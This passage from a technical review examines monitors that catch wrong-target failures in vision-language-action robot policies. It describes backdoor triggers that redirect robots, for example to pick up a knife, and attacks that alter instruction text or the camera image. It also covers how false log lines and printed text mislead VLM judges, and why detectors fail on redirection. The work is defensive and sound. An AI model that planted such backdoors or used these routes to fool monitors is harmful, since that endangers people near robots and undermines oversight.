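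CheckVLA's response would have the same problem. It queries the same policy again with a new image, which can help when an object has slipped by showing where it is now. When the risk score is only slightly above the threshold, CheckVLA also keeps the new chunk close to the old one to avoid a sudden jerk. If the old chunk was heading for the wrong cup, this would help preserve the mistake. A review of 140 failures that still occurred with CheckVLA attributed 14.3% to the policy misunderstanding the task or generating the wrong actions, which a correct alarm could not have fixed.

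### Stopping, asking and naming the target again

If the alarm comes before contact, the robot can simply stop. If it is already holding the blue cup, it should keep the gripper closed, because letting go could break the cup. It can then put the cup back if the monitor recorded where it stood.

After that, something has to change before the next attempt. Asking a person is the most dependable way to resolve an unclear request, such as "the white cup" when there are three. The person could click on the right cup in the camera image, which would also give an object tracker its starting point. But if the policy accepts only words, someone or something still has to turn the click into a description it can follow.

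Changing the target's description, for example from "the can closest to the airplane" to "the crushed Coke can", can help if the policy misunderstood the original. It helps less if the arm follows a memorised movement. Even marking the correct object with a red dot only partly solved the problem in the BEHAVIOR-Spatial tests.

*FIT-MAC* describes a system with a verifier that reports a target failure if it finds that the system has selected the wrong object or that the choice is unclear. If the selected object is right but the arm approaches another one, the verifier instead treats this as an execution failure, which selecting the target again would not fix.

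### Recovering on a real robot

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor together with ready-made recovery behaviours. The monitor is a fine-tuned VLM that receives the instruction and recent camera images. In about 0.2 seconds, it estimates the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and whether the task is complete.

On a real two-armed robot, one arm had to pick up a reel and pass it to the other, which had to place it in a box. In 40 trials, 18 failure events occurred. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13. The robot completed 35 of the 40 trials, and the monitor never triggered an unnecessary recovery.

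Ajith and colleagues do not report what kinds of failure the 18 events were. The examples in their introduction are missed grasps, dropped objects and skills that end too early. The task gave the robot little opportunity to take the wrong object or choose the wrong destination, so the result is mainly evidence that detection and recovery can work together on a real robot. With only 18 events, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%.

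MotorMind provides a clearer example of a corrected target. It uses a general-purpose VLM, rather than a VLA, to control the arm through short commands such as moving forward by 12 mm. The same model also monitors the robot in the background. If the monitor detects a wrong target, it can cancel the remaining commands once the current one ends. For example, this can prevent the robot from placing a wrong object it has already grasped.

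In one real rollout, the robot had to put a blue cube in a box, but the gripper first moved above a white bowl instead of the cube. Before the robot grasped anything, the monitor reported the mismatch and the VLM located the cube again in a new image. The robot then completed the task.

This is a single example, and Li, Song and colleagues do not report how often the monitor catches such errors. In simulation, removing the ability to revise the plan reduced success from 66.7% to 36.7%. This suggests that the response to a problem matters a great deal, but the comparison did not test the monitor itself. MotorMind's monitor also has more time than it would with a typical VLA. MotorMind's rollouts on the standard LIBERO tasks averaged 223 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a fine-tuned π0.5.

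### Steering the policy towards the object

If the policy tends to follow a habit, a program can try to strengthen the influence of what is actually on the table. Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, do this by running the policy on two images, the real one and one without the objects. If v_real and v_empty are the resulting velocities in the flow-matching process, the corrected velocity is

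v = v_empty + w · (v_real − v_empty).

Suppose the policy's sideways velocity is 3 to the left with the empty image and 1 to the left with the real one, so the objects contribute 2 to the right. Setting w = 1 gives the usual velocity of 1 to the left, while w = 2 gives 1 to the right.

TAG raised π0.5's average success from 29.4% to 55.4% on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that includes picking a particular playing card from several similar ones. In one example, π0.5 without TAG took the wrong card when asked for the three of diamonds, but with TAG it took the right one.

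However, TAG also requires fine-tuning, with the target erased from 10% of the training images. On the standard LIBERO tasks, most of the gain appears to come from this training. π0.5 succeeded in 95.2% of rollouts before fine-tuning. Afterward, it succeeded in 97.1% without steering (w = 1) and 97.5% with the best setting (w = 1.25). The VLABench comparison combines the effects of fine-tuning and steering.

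The image without objects stays the same throughout the rollout and is either the empty background or entirely black. Erasing objects from every new image instead lowered success on LIBERO's long tasks from 97.0% to about 14%, probably because of small inconsistencies between frames.

TAG might not correct the arm after a wrong-target alarm. Because the background image contains neither cup, the difference between the two velocities reflects the influence of both cups. Amplifying that difference helps if the policy already uses the instruction to distinguish the cups, but if the policy tends to reach for the blue cup, the correction could pull the arm toward it more strongly.

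## Do the monitors work when an attacker redirects the robot?

Some monitors can detect a redirected robot, but how well they work depends heavily on the policy and on whether the monitor has data from the same tasks. In the most direct test, five general anomaly and failure monitors caught between 0.3% and 43% of redirected rollouts on unfamiliar tasks. The one that caught 43% also raised false alarms on 43% of harmless rollouts. TMT, a detector built for tampered policies, caught 83% of the redirected rollouts. The test did not include object trackers or VLM judges, which compare the robot's target with the instruction.

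### Tampered policies and altered inputs

Someone who tampers with a policy's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the policy respond to a trigger, such as a particular object in view, but behave normally without it. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the trigger may make the robot fail in no particular way, drift gradually off course, or pursue a goal that the attacker chose, which is a deliberate wrong-target failure.

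In *TMT* (2026), a real robot arm was told to put a carrot in a pot. It normally did so, but when an eggplant was in view, it picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. In simulation, a policy with this kind of backdoor completed 95.0% of its tasks without the trigger and 0.4% with it, so ordinary testing would give the operator no reason to suspect a problem.

Redirecting a robot is harder than disrupting it. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors meant only to stop the robot from completing its task worked almost every time in simulation. Backdoors meant to make the robot perform a sequence of actions the attacker chose worked in 58.4% of simulated trials on average, and in 50% of trials on a real arm.

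An attacker can also leave the policy intact and alter its inputs. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies attacks that redirect the robot by changing only the instruction text. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that an altered patch in the camera's view can make different VLAs fail.

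### Why redirection is hard to detect

A disrupted robot may wander away from the objects or drop what it is holding. A redirected robot instead approaches, grasps and carries an object as it would in a normal task, but with the wrong goal. The argument that an action monitor can't distinguish a mistaken lift of the blue cup from a correct one applies equally when an attacker caused the mistake.

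Monitors that check whether successive plans agree may not help either. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, tested two of them on policies under attack. They generally gave attacked rollouts higher scores than normal ones, but at their recommended thresholds they raised no alarm during a total task failure. These attacks disrupted the task, so the robot's behaviour was probably easier to recognise as wrong than a smooth grasp of another object.

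### How TMT works

TMT monitors the policy's internal activity. An operator first runs the policy without any trigger, then trains two small networks on these harmless rollouts, leaving the policy unchanged.

1. **Input check:** The policy turns image patches and words into tokens, which are lists of numbers. The first network learns what these tokens normally look like, given the average of the tokens at the previous query.
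2. **Layer check:** Each layer of the policy changes the tokens. The second network learns to predict these changes.
3. **Choice of layer:** When the input check flags a rollout on a familiar task and the layer changes are also abnormal, TMT treats it as an incident. It finds the pair of adjacent layers where the change was most abnormal and monitors that pair from then on.
4. **Alarm:** Each check has its own threshold, set from harmless rollouts. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

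For the input check, the network trains on mixtures of the tokens X and random noise ε, and learns to predict ε − X. When TMT later gives it tokens without noise, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages to zero. If f(X) is the actual prediction, N the number of tokens and d the length of each, the score is

s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N·d).

Suppose a familiar token is (2, 1) and the network predicts (−1.9, −1.1). The sum is (0.1, −0.1), so the score is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. For an unfamiliar token (−1, 3), the network might predict (−1, −1), which gives a sum of (−2, 2) and a score of 4.

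For the layer check, let H₁ and H₂ be the tokens before and after a layer. The second network receives H₁ and predicts (H₂ − H₁)/σ, where σ is the usual size of the change at that layer. The score averages only the errors of the worst-predicted tokens, so an abnormality in a small part of the image can still produce a high score.

The researchers trained TMT on three of LIBERO's long tasks and tested it on others, using tampered versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The false-alarm rate here is the share of trigger-free rollouts that set off an alarm, whether or not the robot succeeded.

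| Effect of the attack | Attacked rollouts caught | False alarms | Average delay after the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries |
| Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries |

The delay covers only the rollouts that TMT caught. For redirection, it was usually short enough for the alarm to come before the robot grasped anything. But if an attacker redirected one rollout in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every correct one at these rates.

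The layer check accounted for nearly all of TMT's detections of redirection on new tasks. The input check alone caught 95.4% of redirected rollouts when TMT had trained on all the tasks, but only 0.57% on new ones. The 83.43% therefore measures detection after an earlier incident has shown TMT which layers to monitor, not detection of a first attack during an unfamiliar task.

### How general monitors did on redirected robots

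*TMT* also reports results for ten other detectors on the same attack. Five are general anomaly or failure monitors. FIPER, RND and ReDiffuser use different forms of random network distillation, the novelty measure described earlier. LogpZO measures how unusual the image features and robot state are, and Deep SVDD measures the distance from the centre of harmless examples. The table also includes *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor defence. Each cell gives the share of redirected rollouts caught, then the false-alarm rate.

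| Detector | OpenVLA-OFT, new tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, familiar tasks | π0.5, new tasks | π0.5 on a real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 83%, 9% | 95%, 1% | 88%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| FIPER (novelty score only) | 5%, 1% | 70%, 4% | 87%, 8% | 100%, 27% |
| RND | 1%, 37% | 86%, 3% | 0%, 25% | 100%, 0% |
| ReDiffuser | 15%, 0% | 69%, 4% | 14%, 7% | 100%, 17% |
| LogpZO | 0%, 41% | 100%, 12% | 1%, 30% | 67%, 0% |
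| Deep SVDD | 43%, 43% | 62%, 4% | 13%, 11% | 83%, 17% |
| TrustVLA | 18%, 51% | 19%, 22% | 16%, 42% | 0%, 8% |

On new tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, four of the five general monitors had an AUROC below 0.5, including FIPER at 0.297, which means they usually scored a harmless rollout higher than a redirected one. The unfamiliar tasks evidently raised their abnormality scores more than the attack did. When they were trained on all the tasks, their detection rates rose to between 62% and almost 100%.

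The researchers used only FIPER's novelty score and left out its action-chunk entropy. The full monitor needs both to raise an alarm, so at the same novelty threshold it could not have caught more than the 5% in the first column. It might have raised fewer false alarms on the real arm.

FIPER's novelty score detected 5% of redirected rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT and 87% with π0.5, so neither figure is a general detection rate. In the real-arm test, which covered only two new tasks, RND did as well as TMT, although RND had detected none of the redirected π0.5 rollouts in simulation.

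This directly tests general monitors on wrong-target behaviour, but it differs from the two-cups problem in two ways. The trigger object was in view during the attack and absent from the harmless rollouts, so a monitor could have reacted to the object instead of the wrong goal. The robot also never picked up the attacker's object in the harmless rollouts, so its behaviour during the attack was new. Neither clue is present when a policy falls back on a familiar task by itself, so the high detection rates on familiar tasks probably overstate how well these monitors would detect ordinary wrong targets.

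A useful control would be to show the trigger object to an untampered policy. If the monitor still raised an alarm, it would be detecting the object and not the redirection.

### Removing the trigger from the image

TrustVLA raises an alarm and also tries to repair the policy's input. It measures how uncertainty varies across image patches and layers. If the pattern is abnormal, it searches for a small region of the image that, when covered, returns the pattern to normal. It then fills in that region based on its surroundings.

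Fu and colleagues report that TrustVLA detected 99.5% and 100% of rollouts under two attacks that made the robot fail, with no false alarms in 2,000 harmless rollouts for each attack. In the *TMT* comparison, it also caught every rollout under the disruptive attack, which suggests that the *TMT* researchers implemented it properly. But it caught only 18% of redirected rollouts on new tasks and raised false alarms on 51% of harmless ones. These results indicate that success against disruption is weak evidence that a defence can detect redirection.

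Bera, a defence by Li, Fu and colleagues, uses the shift of deep-layer attention towards the trigger mentioned earlier. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the features of each image patch with those from successful rollouts and marks patches that are unusually far from the average.
2. It identifies the patches that receive the most attention in the middle and deep layers, and keeps only those that the first step also marked.
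3. It covers these patches, and a separate network reconstructs that part of the image from the rest. The policy then receives the reconstructed image.

The researchers tested Bera on real robots with two tampered policies and four tasks, running 30 trials for each combination. The attacks made the robot perform a hazardous movement, such as hitting a table. Bera reduced the attacks' success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%. In trials without a trigger, it reduced the number of successes by at most one in 30. In trials with the trigger, the robot using one of the policies completed its original task 74% of the time with Bera, compared with 34% with the best alternative defence.

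Li, Fu and colleagues did not test redirection to another object, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. An operator could treat every erased region as an alarm, but would first need to measure how often Bera erases something harmless. For example, if the user asked for an unusual cup, Bera might erase that cup.

TMT also repaired the policy itself by retraining it to act the same way with the trigger in view as without it. For the redirecting attack, this raised success on the user's task from 0.4% to 94.8%, while success without the trigger fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The training needs images that contain the trigger, so it is possible only after the operator has identified the attack.

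### Which parts of the monitor are independent?

If the user asks for the carrot and a tampered policy takes the knife, a monitor with its own vision model and the user's original request should detect the knife in the gripper. The backdoor is in the policy's weights, so the eggplant that triggers it has no special effect on the monitor. This reasoning is sound, but none of the studies here tested an object tracker or VLM judge on a robot redirected by a backdoor.

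The monitor has to receive the instruction directly from the user. If an attacker changes the text on its way to the policy and the monitor receives the changed version, the monitor may approve the wrong action. Checking the text for signs of tampering only partly solves the problem. In *AttackVLA*, screening the instructions with a separate language model reduced the average success rate of the redirecting attack on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%.

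The monitor also should not rely on text from the policy. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed three VLMs video clips of robots losing progress and added a log line stating that the robot was making progress. They used clips that the VLM had judged correctly when played both forwards and in reverse. With the false line, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its correct answer in 32 of 91 clips, compared with none for a neutral line. A warning that the log might be wrong reduced this to 1 of 91. Zhao and Yang wrote the log lines themselves, so the test measures how easily text can mislead a VLM, not how often this happens in deployment. They recommend withholding the log when the VLM has to assess what is visible.

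A monitor that uses a separate vision model still sees the same scene as the policy, so the same attack could mislead both. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that printed text in the workspace misled general-purpose VLMs in roughly 3% to 30% of trials, depending on the model and command. Those VLMs were planning the robot's actions, not monitoring them. Zhao and Yang also cite a benchmark in which misleading signs in generated videos changed the verdicts of some VLM safety monitors. The altered patches in Xu and colleagues' study affected VLAs of different designs, so using a different model as the monitor does not guarantee protection. A depth sensor or a second camera could help, as with mistakes that no attacker caused.

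The monitor and the robot's model also need separate origins. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a language-model judge may share the planner's vulnerabilities if both use the same model, similar prompts or the same source of information about the scene. One of the backdoors in the TrustVLA tests survived further training on clean data, so a monitor fine-tuned from the same tampered model could inherit it.

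Monitors that read the policy's internals have a different weakness. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot policies, point out that such signals describe the model and relate only indirectly to how well it performs the task. If an attacker has tampered with the policy, the monitor's evidence comes from the compromised component. The TMT and TrustVLA results show that this evidence can still be useful, because the tested backdoors left traces in the policy's activity. But Fu and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to their defence, and the TMT comparison used existing attacks that were not designed to defeat TMT.

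The usual statistical guarantees offer little assurance against an attacker who redirects the robot. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, observes that existing guarantees for runtime monitors assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. Conformal calibration limits only false alarms, so it gives no assurance of detection under attack. Combining two independent monitors also stops helping if an attacker can mislead both with the same change to the scene.
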